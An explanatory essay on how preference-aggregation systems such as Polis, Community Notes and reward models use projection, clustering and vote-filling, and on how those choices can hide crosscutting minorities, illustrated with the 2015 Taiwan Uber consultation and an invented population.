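# How dimensionality reduction and clustering choices decide whose views count in preference aggregation

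## What gets compressed when many people's views are combined?

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgments into a result that someone can act on. Elections do this by counting ballots, and opinion polls by reporting percentages. Since the early 2010s, people have also used software for a more open-ended version of the task, in which participants write their own proposals or corrections, others respond to them, and a program works out who tends to agree with whom. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar problem because they train the models on the choices of many people who do not all want the same kind of answer.

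Combining many people's views always produces a result far smaller than the data behind it. Whoever designs the method decides what the result keeps and so, often without meaning to, whose views a reader can still find in it. Three widely used systems differ in how they do this.

Polis is an open-source website on which participants vote on short statements that they and others have written. Its software places participants on a two-dimensional map, sorts them into opinion groups and lists the statements that divide or unite those groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

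In Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, users write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes. The software places every rater and every note on one axis of disagreement, and X shows a note publicly only once raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful.

A reward model is a program that learns from human comparisons of answers to score new answers. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments when they train a language model, so that it learns to write answers that score well.

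### Votes and comparisons

Polis and Community Notes both start from votes, which can be arranged in a vote matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement. Polis codes an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and leaves the cell empty if the participant never saw the statement. In Community Notes, the rows are raters and the columns are notes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which describes the system when it was a pilot under that name, codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) treats both tables as cases of a "will matrix", in which each row is a person and each column is an item that people can judge.

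These tables are large and mostly empty. Polis has been used for thousands of conversations tied to policy making, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the records of 119 of them. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, which would fill about a quarter of a table with roughly 42,500 cells. The typical participant voted for about four minutes. The table for X is much emptier. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) used 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters gave to 2.33 million notes, which fill about one cell in 11,700.

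Developers train reward models on comparisons between answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a question with two answers side by side and chose one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that developers collect comparisons because people can choose between two answers more easily and reliably than they can score each one.

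A comparison is easy to give but carries little information. A person may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity before choosing, but the record holds only the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this as the compression of a rich judgment into a single comparison. People also contradict themselves. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it shows why an engineer might treat disagreement in such data as noise, because some of it is. But in the pooled data, a steady disagreement between two kinds of people looks the same as one person's wavering.

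Vote matrices and comparisons also differ in whether they keep each person's answers together, which matters for minorities. Each row of a vote matrix holds one person's answers, so an analyst can check whether the same people object to two statements. Comparisons lose that link when developers pool them without recording who made each choice.

### Why anyone reduces them

Votes are compressed because nobody can take in the full table of them. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, writes that a large online deliberation soon has more proposals than any participant can consider. Each person therefore sees only a small part of the discussion, and the platform has to provide an overview that fits on an ordinary screen. Grossi calls this "sense-making" and asks whether the overview treats all participants and ideas fairly.

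People's comparisons of answers are compressed into a reward model because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could judge. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents the reward model as a way to ask people less often. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model, used an existing open reward model and collected no new human judgments for this step. Its prompts came from a dataset that also contained people's choices between answers, but the training used only the prompts, and the reward model supplied every score. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using Direct Preference Optimization, one of the methods that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) introduces. This training still has to give the language model some way of answering people who disagree.

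### Means, projections, clusters and rewards

The simplest reduction is a mean. Suppose ten residents of a town vote on a new bus lane, and five agree while five disagree. If agreement is coded as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, the mean is 0. It would also be 0 if all ten had passed, so the mean doesn't distinguish a divided town from an indifferent one.

A projection replaces many columns with a few axes. If every resident who wants the bus lane also wants higher parking fees, and every opponent of one opposes the other, a single axis from "for cars" to "against cars" can replace both columns without losing information. But if a third column records responses to a statement about opening the library on Sundays, and those responses are unrelated to views on cars, two residents at the same point on the axis may disagree about the library, and the axis won't show it.

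Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which people differ most. This is equivalent to minimizing the total squared distance between people's full answers and their places on the reduced map. PCA doesn't label the axes, so analysts name them afterwards. Revel and Pénigaud describe an early use from the 1970s, in which people rated 200 to 300 words on a seven-point scale and analysts interpreted one of the resulting axes as duty versus pleasure.

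How much variation a few axes miss depends on the population. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of specialists in language technology, applied PCA to 101 features per respondent. The first eight axes captured 41% of the variance (the total amount by which answers differed), and reaching 80% required 34 axes. According to the report, dividing respondents into a few opposing camps would miss much of the disagreement within each camp.

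Clustering sorts people into groups by the similarity of their answers. In k-means, the version Polis uses, the analyst or the software sets the number of groups, K, and the method looks for K groups whose members are as close as possible to their own group's average. Six people at positions 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 on a line fall into two groups with averages of 2 and 10, with a clear gap between them. Six people at positions 1 to 6 also fall into two groups, with averages of 2 and 5, even though the person at 3 is as close to the person at 4 as to the person at 2.

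Grossi has a different worry, that k-means, which minimises a total over everyone, may leave some people in a group whose average is far from their own views. Community Notes does not use groups. Wojcik and colleagues chose a continuous axis for it partly to avoid the extra assumptions that clustering requires.

A reward model reduces people's judgments to one score per answer. Suppose ten people compare a short and a long reply to a question about treating a mild burn, and seven prefer the short one. The model might give the short reply 1.8 and the long one 1.0, a gap that reflects the seven-to-three split. The scores don't show who preferred the long reply, or whether those three people shared a reason, such as living hours from the nearest clinic.

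*From Approximation to Emergence* defends the method by noting that using it does not mean claiming human values are literally a single number; the score is a proxy that makes the mathematics tractable. That fairly describes what the designers believe, but the language model in training receives only the score and no other information about the people behind it. Some newer reward models do more work before scoring. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) first reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, but it still produces a helpfulness score for each and a ranking.

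Every summary leaves something out, and Small and colleagues say the same of measurement in general. Revel and Pénigaud go further, arguing that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure that represents it, so there is no neutral summary to check the others against. If they are right, saying that a method compresses people's views is not much of a criticism. A criticism has to identify the people whom a particular method drops and show that another method, or the raw table, would have kept them.

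### Crosscutting minorities

Some minorities are easy to preserve because their members share a minority view on many statements at once. For example, the members of a farming community within a larger county might vote alike on water, roads, schools and taxes, and differ from everyone else on most of them. Their rows in the vote matrix would resemble one another, so a map or a clustering would tend to place them in a group of their own.

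A crosscutting minority consists of people who share a minority view on one issue but are spread across all sides of the main divides. Small and colleagues describe political parties as a kind of clustering that often forces voters to give up positions they care about because no party combines them. For example, a left-wing voter and a right-wing voter may both oppose a planned airport but never be grouped together in any account of the election.

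The best-known case from Small and colleagues seems to contain a minority that the reported opinion groups did not show. In 2015, a public consultation in Taiwan used Polis to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber, and 1,238 participants remained in the analysis after filtering. The first PCA axis ran from opponents of Uber to supporters and accounted for 22% of the variance. The second accounted for 6.2% and followed attitudes to regulation, which were largely independent of attitudes to Uber. Most people favoured regulation. Those most strongly against regulation tended to be firmly for or firmly against Uber, and the two opinion groups that Polis reported were Uber's supporters and its opponents. This evidence is only suggestive, because Small and colleagues judged the position of the anti-regulation participants by looking at the map. Andreou and Sirivianos describe a similar possibility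 on X, where two raters can share a political position but differ in how far they trust health agencies, mainstream news outlets or official statistics.

### The example population

In real data, it is hard to tell whether a method has missed a minority, because nobody knows beforehand which minorities exist. An invented population of 100 people avoids this problem. Each person votes on all eleven statements without passing.

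Six statements concern a first issue, and 50 people agree with all six while 50 disagree with all six. Three statements concern a second issue, and 50 people agree with all three while 50 disagree with all three. The last two concern a third issue, and 20 people agree with both while 80 disagree with both. The three splits are independent, so 25 people hold each of the four combinations of views on the first two issues, and 5 of those 25 belong to the minority of 20 on the third.

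| First issue (6 statements) | Second issue (3 statements) | Agree on third issue (2 statements) | Disagree on third issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Agree | Disagree | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Disagree | Agree | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Disagree | Disagree | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All | All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 20 are a crosscutting minority in the strictest sense, since they make up exactly a fifth of every combination. Each member agrees with four others on all eleven statements, and with the 20 majority members in the same row of the table on nine. Each agrees with the remaining 15 members of the minority on only eight, five or two, depending on which of the larger issues separate them. By number of shared answers, each member therefore has more in common with 20 people who reject the minority's view than with most of those who hold it.

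Suppose instead that all 20 came from the first row, so that 20 of the 25 people there agreed on the third issue and nobody in the other rows did. The mean of every column would stay the same, at 0 for the first nine statements and −0.6 for the last two. But a method that separated the four combinations would now put the whole minority in one group, even if it wasn't designed to find them.

Real opinions are never this tidy, and real participants skip most statements, but this example has a known answer. The raw percentages show 20% agreement with each of the last two statements, but they don't show that the same 20 people agreed with both. In a conversation with 128 statements, few readers would get as far as those two. People and training programs instead use a map, a list of opinion groups, a set of published notes or a reward model's scores. The example lets us check whether any of these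 outputs shows that the 20 people exist.

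## How does Polis turn votes into a map, opinion groups and lists of statements?

Polis recalculates its map of participants, opinion groups and lists of statements as votes arrive. It first reduces each participant's votes to two numbers that give their position on the map. It then groups people by position and uses the votes to find the statements that set each group apart or have support in all of them. Small and colleagues, who develop Polis, published the procedure in 2021, and Gelauff compared it with the current source code in 2026.

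### From votes to a map

Before the calculation, the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement and leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes. It then subtracts each statement's average from its column, so that only differences from the average affect the result.

The software finds the axes by power iteration, a method of repeated weighting. Suppose four town residents vote on a bus lane, higher parking fees and opening the library on Sundays. Residents 1 and 2 agree with the bus lane and the fees, while residents 3 and 4 disagree with both. Residents 1 and 3 agree with opening the library, and residents 2 and 4 disagree.

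The method starts with arbitrary weights, say 1 for every statement. Each resident's score is the sum of their votes, each multiplied by the statement's weight, which gives 3, 1, −1 and −3. Each statement's new weight is the sum of the votes on it, each multiplied by the resident's score, which gives 8 for the bus lane, 8 for the fees and 4 for the library. Only the proportions matter, so these weights simplify to 2 : 2 : 1. Another round makes them 4 : 4 : 1, and the next 8 : 8 : 1. As the rounds continue, the library's relative weight approaches zero, and the first axis comes to measure only opinion about cars.

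If X is the vote matrix after subtracting the averages and w is the list of weights, each round replaces w with XᵀXw and rescales it to length one. The second axis is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. In the town example, this is the library axis. Each of the three columns has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The car axis accounts for 2 of that total, or 67%, and the library axis for the other 33%. Reports on Polis use percentages of variance in this sense.

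Polis computes only two axes, however many statements there are. Small and colleagues chose power iteration for this because it can update the axes quickly during a live conversation. A few new votes move the axes only slightly, so the software can start from the previous ones. A participant's coordinates on the map are their scores on the two axes, with a correction for people who cast few votes.

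### From the map to opinion groups

Polis clusters people using only these coordinates, so two people at almost the same point will normally be in the same opinion group, however much they disagree about statements that have little weight on either axis.

Polis runs k-means twice. In each run, the software places K centres on the map, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The first run uses K = 100, so in a conversation with 1,200 people the clusters average about twelve people each. Small and colleagues added these clusters mainly to reduce the data the website must send whenever it redraws the map, and the clusters have no political meaning.

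The second run sorts the small clusters into opinion groups. Nobody tells the software how many groups to expect, so it tries K = 2, 3, 4 and 5 and compares the results by their silhouette coefficient. For any point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

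and the coefficient for the whole clustering is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that groups are tight and far apart. A value near 0 means that points lie about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own, and a negative value that many of them would fit better elsewhere.

Dividing six people at positions 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 on a line into two groups of three gives a coefficient of 0.83. If k-means has to make three groups, it splits one of the trios and the coefficient falls to 0.49. For six people spaced evenly from 1 to 6, the coefficient is 0.51 with two groups and 0.42 with three. Two groups have the higher coefficient in both cases, although only the first line has a wide gap in the middle. The coefficient can rank these divisions, but it can't compare them with leaving everyone in one group, because calculating b requires a second group.

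A few votes can change which K scores best, especially early in a conversation. Small and colleagues therefore designed Polis to adopt a new K only after it scores best four times in a row. If a conversation has two groups and K = 3 scores best in three recalculations in a row but not in the fourth, participants continue to see two groups and the count starts again.

Gelauff found that the current code also limits K, the number of groups, to 2 plus one for every twelve small clusters, up to a maximum of 5. Five groups therefore become possible once there are 36 small clusters. All the conversations in Gelauff's analysis were large enough to allow five groups, but of the 114 with a recorded number of groups, 85 ended with two, 20 with three, six with four and three with five.

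Besides the axes, each recalculation in the current software inherits the centres of the small clusters and of the opinion groups, as well as the running count towards a new K. The final groups therefore depend partly on the order in which votes arrived and on when the software processed them. Random starting points matter much less. When Gelauff restarted the calculation six times for each of 180 conversations, the groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases. But the files that Polis exports contain only the final state, and Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from them. A convener, the person or body running a conversation, cannot check the published groups by repeating the calculation.

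### From groups to lists of statements

Once it has the groups, the software returns to the votes that people actually cast, without the averages it used to fill empty cells. For a group g, a statement c and a response v (agree, disagree or pass), it estimates how likely a member of the group is to give that response:

P(v, g, c) = (1 + N(v, g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

Here N(v, g, c) is the number of group members who gave the response, and N(g, c) is the number who voted on the statement, including those who passed. A pass therefore lowers a group's agreement rate as much as a disagreement does.

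The added 1 and 2 keep small numbers of votes from producing extreme rates. One agreement from one voter gives a rate of 2/3 instead of 100%, and a group that has not yet voted gets a rate of 1/2 instead of requiring a division by zero. The effect fades as votes accumulate, so 80 agreements from 100 voters give 79%. *Group Informed Consensus*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, describes the additions as a naive prior, meaning a neutral guess that real votes gradually replace. The guess fits a choice between two responses better than one among three, because before anyone votes, agree, disagree and pass each have an estimated rate of 1/2, which adds up to 150%.

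A statement's representativeness for a group compares the group's rate with the rate among everyone outside it:

R(v, g, c) = P(v, g, c) / P(v, everyone outside g, c)

A value of 3 for agreement means that members of the group agree three times as often as other participants. A high ratio can come from only a few votes, so the software multiplies it by a statistic that grows with the evidence that the group really differs from everyone else. It ranks statements by the result. For each group's list, it first looks for statements that the group is distinctive in supporting. If it finds none, it looks for statements that the group is distinctive in rejecting.

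Group-aware consensus multiplies the estimated agreement rates of all the groups:

C(c) = P(agree, g₁, c) × P(agree, g₂, c) × … for every opinion group

Suppose a town's conversation has two opinion groups. In the larger group, 78 people voted on two proposals, and in the smaller group, 18 did, with nobody choosing "pass".

| Proposal | Larger group: agree (estimated rate) | Smaller group: agree (estimated rate) | Agreement among all 96 | Group-aware consensus |
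|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the market square | 75 of 78 (0.95) | 1 of 18 (0.10) | 79% | 0.095 |
| Widen the pavements | 55 of 78 (0.70) | 13 of 18 (0.70) | 71% | 0.49 |

Agreement with the ban has a representativeness of 9.5 for the larger group, and disagreement has a representativeness of 18 for the smaller group, so the ban is a strong candidate for describing what divides them. Agreement with wider pavements has a representativeness of 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish either group from the other. A majority count would rank the ban first, but group-aware consensus ranks wider pavements first, with a score five times as high.

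This reversal is the designers' main argument for the score. Small and colleagues say it protects minority dissent against the tyranny of the majority. The Computational Democracy Project explains that one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high even if every other group supports it unanimously. The score favours a proposal with 70–80% support in every group over one that a couple of large groups can carry alone. The project also said, in a list of analysis tasks, that even a statement with 90% agreement could have "a very important minority viewpoint" against it.

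This score serves the 18 people in the smaller group better than a single percentage for the whole town would. But they benefit only if the software puts them in a group of their own, and the Project warns that the score can change considerably with the choice of groups.

### What participants and conveners see

Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time. They can also write their own statements of up to 140 characters in a box below. Small and colleagues left out reply threads so that no individual could drag a conversation off topic.

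The convener decides whether participants also see the results, and has three options. The first hides the results. The second is a simple view that shows a few divisive statements and a few with broad support, each with a chart of the votes. The third is a full view that shows the map with an outline around each opinion group, and lists majority opinions. Clicking on a group shows the statements that best separate it from everyone else.

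In the full view, people can learn which group they belong to while they are still voting. Small and colleagues intended this because they hypothesized that seeing group identities and common ground together would help move deadlocked policy questions. They found that the map engaged younger, more educated and more technically confident audiences but put others off. They also acknowledged that the display might bias later votes and that nobody had yet measured its effect.

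Conveners get a more detailed report that updates as people vote. They can share it with participants through a link and sort all its statements by group-aware consensus. The *Areas of uncertainty* section lists statements that drew a pass from more than 30% of the people who saw them.

Conveners also influence the calculation's input by choosing the question, writing the opening statements and deciding which of the participants' statements to admit. Small and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the time of a meeting, because the answers vary along too few dimensions. They also consider Polis a poor fit for ranking options and say it needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements.

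### The 2015 Uber consultation

The Taiwanese consultation on Uber was part of vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulation. vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement's protests. g0v, a group of civic technologists, had tried Polis and brought it into the process. Facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different genders and from different regions.

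Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software excluded people who had cast fewer than seven votes. This left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. That is about as many people as in an opinion poll, but these participants had responded to invitations and advertisements, so we can't infer from the size of an opinion group how many people in Taiwan held its views.

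The statements most representative of the group opposed to Uber concerned public safety, lax regulation, unfair competition with taxi companies and a lack of transparency. Supporters stood out for preferring Uber's service, believing its drivers drove more safely, and thinking it was already regulated enough.

The two axes account for 22% and 6.2% of the variance, or 28.2% together, so the map left out nearly three quarters of the variation in the votes. Small and colleagues say the second axis, which is linked to regulation, is weak because regulation had broad support. A statement that divides people evenly has a variance of 1, but one that 90% support and 10% oppose has a variance of only 0.36. The closer participants come to agreeing on an issue, the less that issue can separate them on the map.

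For the same reason, the common ground had to come from the list of statements. Both groups supported making passenger safety the priority, requiring liability insurance, and regulating fairly without protecting any vested interest. They also valued the flexible jobs that ride-sharing could create, and agreed that taxi service was uneven in quality. One of the most widely supported statements was that the government should meet the challenge from Uber while improving the supervision of taxis, so that taxi passengers and drivers could have the same quality of service. According to Small and colleagues, nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport.

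Much of this agreement depended on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The two groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that regulation should be fair. Small and colleagues credit these distinctions to participants writing the statements themselves, and argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed them. That seems right, but it also means Polis finds common ground only where somebody has written a statement that expresses it.

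The facilitators used the results to inform later policy discussions. Small and colleagues, who are describing their own product, write that Polis has helped governments break deadlocks and pass national legislation. The case shows that the procedure can pick out widely supported statements in a heated dispute, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the same facilitators would have arrived at the same list using ordinary percentages.

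### Reification and other ways to draw the groups

Small and colleagues warn that measurements of social life can over time lead to an "over reification" of the dimensions they assess, and this warning applies to their own map. Reifying something means treating a product of analysis as if it were a thing in the world. After a consultation's results show two camps, officials and journalists may start to speak of the two camps, and participants may come to see themselves as belonging to one. Gelauff notes that facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely begin their accounts of a Polis conversation with the number of groups.

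In *Opinion Groups*, the Computational Democracy Project says that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups, and that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find compared with newer methods. The Project still uses k-means because its results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret, which matters when the audience is a town council and the groups must update during the conversation.

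Because Polis is open source and conveners can publish the votes, other people can try different methods on the same conversation. *Red Dwarf*, a Python library, repeats the standard Polis calculation from the raw votes and offers alternatives to each part of it. An analyst can replace PCA, which finds the straight lines of greatest variation, with PaCMAP or LocalMAP, which are designed to keep people with similar votes close together on the map. The analyst can also replace k-means with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of points, doesn't need a number of groups in advance, and can leave people between those regions without a group. The library keeps two dimensions by default, but its *API Reference* documents a setting for keeping more.

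By August 2026, according to Gelauff, two platforms derived from Polis were already using *Red Dwarf* to compute their opinion groups: Agora Citizen Network, whose maker sponsors the library, and Voxit, which Finland uses for national consultations. Gelauff recommends that conveners who stay with Polis decide what they want to learn from the groups, then run their own analysis of the complete votes once voting has closed.

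## Whose votes register when most votes are missing?

In a typical Polis conversation, about three quarters of the vote matrix is empty. The list of statements is often too long to finish, and Grossi adds that people come and go while new statements keep arriving. Polis still has to place people on its map, and the way it does this gives some people's votes more influence than others'.

### The seven-vote minimum

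Small and colleagues introduced the minimum of seven votes because people with fewer would clump around the centre of the map. They call the number somewhat arbitrary. In *Minimum Voting Threshold*, the Computational Democracy Project calls it a "magic number" and says it is sometimes stricter. According to Gelauff, people who have at some point answered every available statement are exempt, and very small conversations have a separate exception.

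A person who casts fewer than the minimum number of votes belongs to no group, so their votes don't affect any group's agreement rate or the group-aware consensus. In *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?*, a convener, CIVITAS-John, noticed that the report also counted only the 49 grouped people across all the statements. The reply pointed to the seven-vote minimum. In the Uber consultation, the analysis excluded more than a third of participants.

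Among 113,257 participants in Gelauff's data, a quarter cast fewer than the minimum of seven votes in their first session, and a tenth cast at most one. The median was 28. Only about 8.5% came back for a second session. Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who casts five votes on a phone and five on a laptop can count as two people, both below the minimum. These figures show how many people the rule affects, but not whether they hold different views from those who stay.

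Small changes to the minimum number of votes also affect who is included in the analysis. A new version of the Polis software briefly used a minimum that rose with the number of statements, reaching 8.8 votes in a conversation with 314 statements. Returning to a minimum of seven raised the number of people included from 428 to 441, according to a developer, jucor (2026), in *IGNORE -- crash from spr#2495*.

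### Filling the gaps with averages

The software fills each missing vote with the statement's average and then subtracts that average, so every missing vote becomes zero. For example, if 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the average is 0.4. Anyone who hasn't voted on it is assigned 0.4, which becomes 0 after the subtraction. A missing vote therefore adds nothing to a person's position, and someone with no votes would sit exactly at the centre.

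This pulls people with few votes towards the centre. Suppose 100 statements have equal weight on an axis, opinion on each is evenly divided, and two people from the same camp hold identical views. One votes on all 100 statements and the other on ten. The second person is placed a tenth as far from the centre as the first, and looks like a moderate on the map.

Averages can also blur real groups. In *Phenomenon that Polis with the most votes are lumped together*, nishio shows this with three groups and three statements, where each group supports only its own statement. With 1 for support and 0 for no support, the groups' answers are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which form an equilateral triangle on a flat map. If the groups are equally large, the average for each statement is 1/3. The table gives the distance from the centre, on the plane of the original triangle, for members of the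 first group who skip some statements.

| Statements the person answered | Row after filling | Distance from the centre, relative to a full voter |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (1, 0, 0) | 100% |
| First and third | (1, 1/3, 0) | 88% |
| Second and third | (1/3, 0, 0) | 33% |
| Only the third | (1/3, 1/3, 0) | 33% |

A member of the second group who answers only the third statement also gets the last row, so the two people land on the same point. No method could separate them, because they gave the same single answer. But the person in the row above rejected both of the other groups' statements, which only members of the first group do. Filling in the missing vote with an average still moves this person two thirds of the way to the centre, even though their votes identify their group. nishio suggests copying the missing vote from people who gave the same answers to the other statements, which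 would restore (1, 0, 0).

### Correcting the pull towards the centre

Polis partly corrects for this pull by multiplying each person's position by

√(C / Cp)

where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 10 of 100 statements has their position multiplied by √10, or about 3.2. In the example with two people from the same camp, this moves the second person from 10% to 32% of the first person's distance. Multiplying by the full ratio of 10 would close the gap, but Small and colleagues found it too aggressive early in a conversation, because it assumes that people will continue to vote as they did at first.

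The correction changes people's distance from the centre but not their direction from it, so it can't separate two people whom the averages have put on the same point.

Scaling up for missing votes can also push people too far out. Polis tends to show the statements with the most weight on the map first. If ten such statements carry half the weight of all 100, someone who votes only on those ten is already half as far out as someone with the same views who votes on all 100. Multiplying by 3.2 then puts them 1.6 times as far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

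In 2021 they also reported a bug that counted statements rejected by moderators as if everyone had voted on them. If a convener had kept 100 statements and rejected another 100, the multiplier for someone with ten votes would have fallen from 3.2 to √(200/110), or about 1.35. They planned to fix the bug in a later release.

The correction does not help statements with few votes. If only a tenth of participants have voted on a statement, the other nine tenths of its column are filled with the average, and the column has about a tenth of the variance it would have if everyone had voted. Because PCA finds the axes that capture the most variance, a statement submitted late has little influence on them, even if it sharply divides the people who saw it.

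### Which statements people get to see

Participants don't choose which statement to vote on next. The software draws one at random, in a step called routing, and gives some statements a greater chance than others. Gelauff sets out the weights from the source code:

weight = [(1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes on the statement so far. If A of those votes are agreements and P are passes, the statement's smoothed agreement rate is a = (A + 1) / (S + 2) and its smoothed pass rate is p = (P + 1) / (S + 2). E is the statement's extremity, which is how far from the centre someone would be if their only vote were to agree with it. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

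The formula rewards agreement but not disagreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has an agreement rate of 11/12, and one that everyone rejects has a rate of 1/12. The formula squares this 11-fold difference, so the first statement has 121 times the weight of the second. After thirty votes, it has 31², or 961, times the weight. The next table gives the weights when E is 0; a statement with no votes has a weight of 5.1.

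| Votes so far | All agree | All disagree | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | 0.37 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.053 | 0.00043 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0000012 |

Passes reduce a statement's weight even more than disagreements do, so a few early passes can keep it hidden for a long time. A pass may mean that the statement is unclear or irrelevant, but the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an ongoing discussion about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language.

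The same formula puts minority views at a disadvantage. In the example population, 20% agree with each statement on the third issue. Such a statement with two agreements and eight disagreements gets one-ninth the weight of a majority-view statement with eight agreements and two disagreements. With many votes, the ratio falls to about one-sixteenth. Extremity can offset part of this gap when a statement separates the main camps, but it does little for statements on a crosscutting issue with little weight on either axis.

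These disadvantages follow from the formula, but Gelauff did not measure how much they change the results of real conversations. Routing was also not always in use. Until January 2018 every statement had the same chance of appearing, so the formula did not affect the Uber consultation, and a bug made the chances equal again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the bug period with others as a natural experiment. Across the analyzed conversations, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing might contribute to this, but so might people writing statements they expect others to accept.

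### Votes the software adds and removes

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records that they agree with it. But they may disagree, for instance if they wrote it to see how many people hold an opposing view. Gelauff predicted submitters' opinions of their own statements from their earlier votes and from how other people's votes on those earlier statements correlated with votes on the new one. This was possible for 6,980 of 14,105 statements, and in 18.5% of these cases the method predicted disagreement where Polis had recorded agreement. Nobody asked the submitters whether the predictions were right, and some will be wrong. An incorrectly recorded agreement can matter for a statement with only five votes, though it makes little difference to one with hundreds.

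If a convener rejects a statement after people have voted on it, the software sets the statement's whole column of votes to zero, so those votes stop affecting the map. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that conveners later rejected, 89% of them from people other than the statement's author. According to jucor, these votes still count towards the seven-vote minimum, so a person who cast eight votes can stay in the analysis after moderation has removed three of them.

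Conveners could use this power against unpopular opinions, but there is some evidence that most don't. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mainly because more people passed on them, and did not draw significantly more disagreement. This comparison covers only statements that at least ten other people had voted on before the rejection. About half of the conversations with a known moderation policy used strict moderation, under which nobody sees a statement until the convener approves it. In those conversations, a convener could reject a minority view before anyone else voted on it, leaving no votes to compare.

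### Short and long lists of statements

The number of statements the convener admits strongly affects how much of the matrix people fill. Gelauff distinguishes "exhaustible" conversations, in which participants tend to vote on most of the available statements, from open-ended ones, which have too many statements for that. The median participant answered about 93% of the available statements in exhaustible conversations and 15% in open-ended ones. Both groups spent a median of 226 seconds on their first session and cast similar numbers of votes (33 and 27, respectively). The percentages are estimates because the exported data don't record which statements were available to each person.

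For a crosscutting minority, the difference between 15% and 93% is larger than it looks, because its members become visible as a minority only when the same people vote on several statements about their issue. If everyone in the example population answered a random 15% of statements, each person would have about a 2% chance of answering both statements on the third issue. On average, fewer than one of the 20 minority members would answer both, compared with about 17 at 93%. Missing votes would affect the first issue less because it has six statements. Even at 15%, about 22 of the 100 people would answer at least two of them.

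In *Closing Commenting Early*, the Computational Democracy Project recommends a compromise, such as keeping a conversation open for two weeks but accepting new statements only in the first. This gives every statement at least a week to collect votes. The drawback is that people who arrive in the second week can vote on other people's statements but can't add their own.

### Better estimates of missing votes

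Grossi calls filling gaps potentially problematic for democracy because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Grossi also notes that averages may be crude and that better ways of collecting or estimating votes could replace them. But better estimates make the first problem worse. Filling a gap with an average adds nothing to a person's position, which comes close to recording no opinion. Predicting that a particular resident opposes the bus lane, and then counting the prediction as a vote, gives that resident a definite opinion that they may not hold.

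One alternative is to copy the most similar person's answer, as *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) does to fill gaps in survey data. According to the study, using several similar people would in principle predict missing answers more precisely, but only using one preserves the original structure of the data.

This could restore the three groups in nishio's example, but it would often fail a crosscutting minority. Suppose one of its 20 members has answered all nine statements on the first two issues and neither of the last two. In the example population, 24 other people gave the same nine answers, and 20 of them reject the minority's view. Copying from one of the 24 at random would therefore assign this person the majority's view five times out of six. If they had answered just one of the last two statements, only four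 people would match them on all ten answers, and all four would share their view on the missing one. The software needs votes on the issue itself to find a view that is independent of the main divides. This is a reason to choose more carefully which statements each person sees, as later work such as *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) tries to do.

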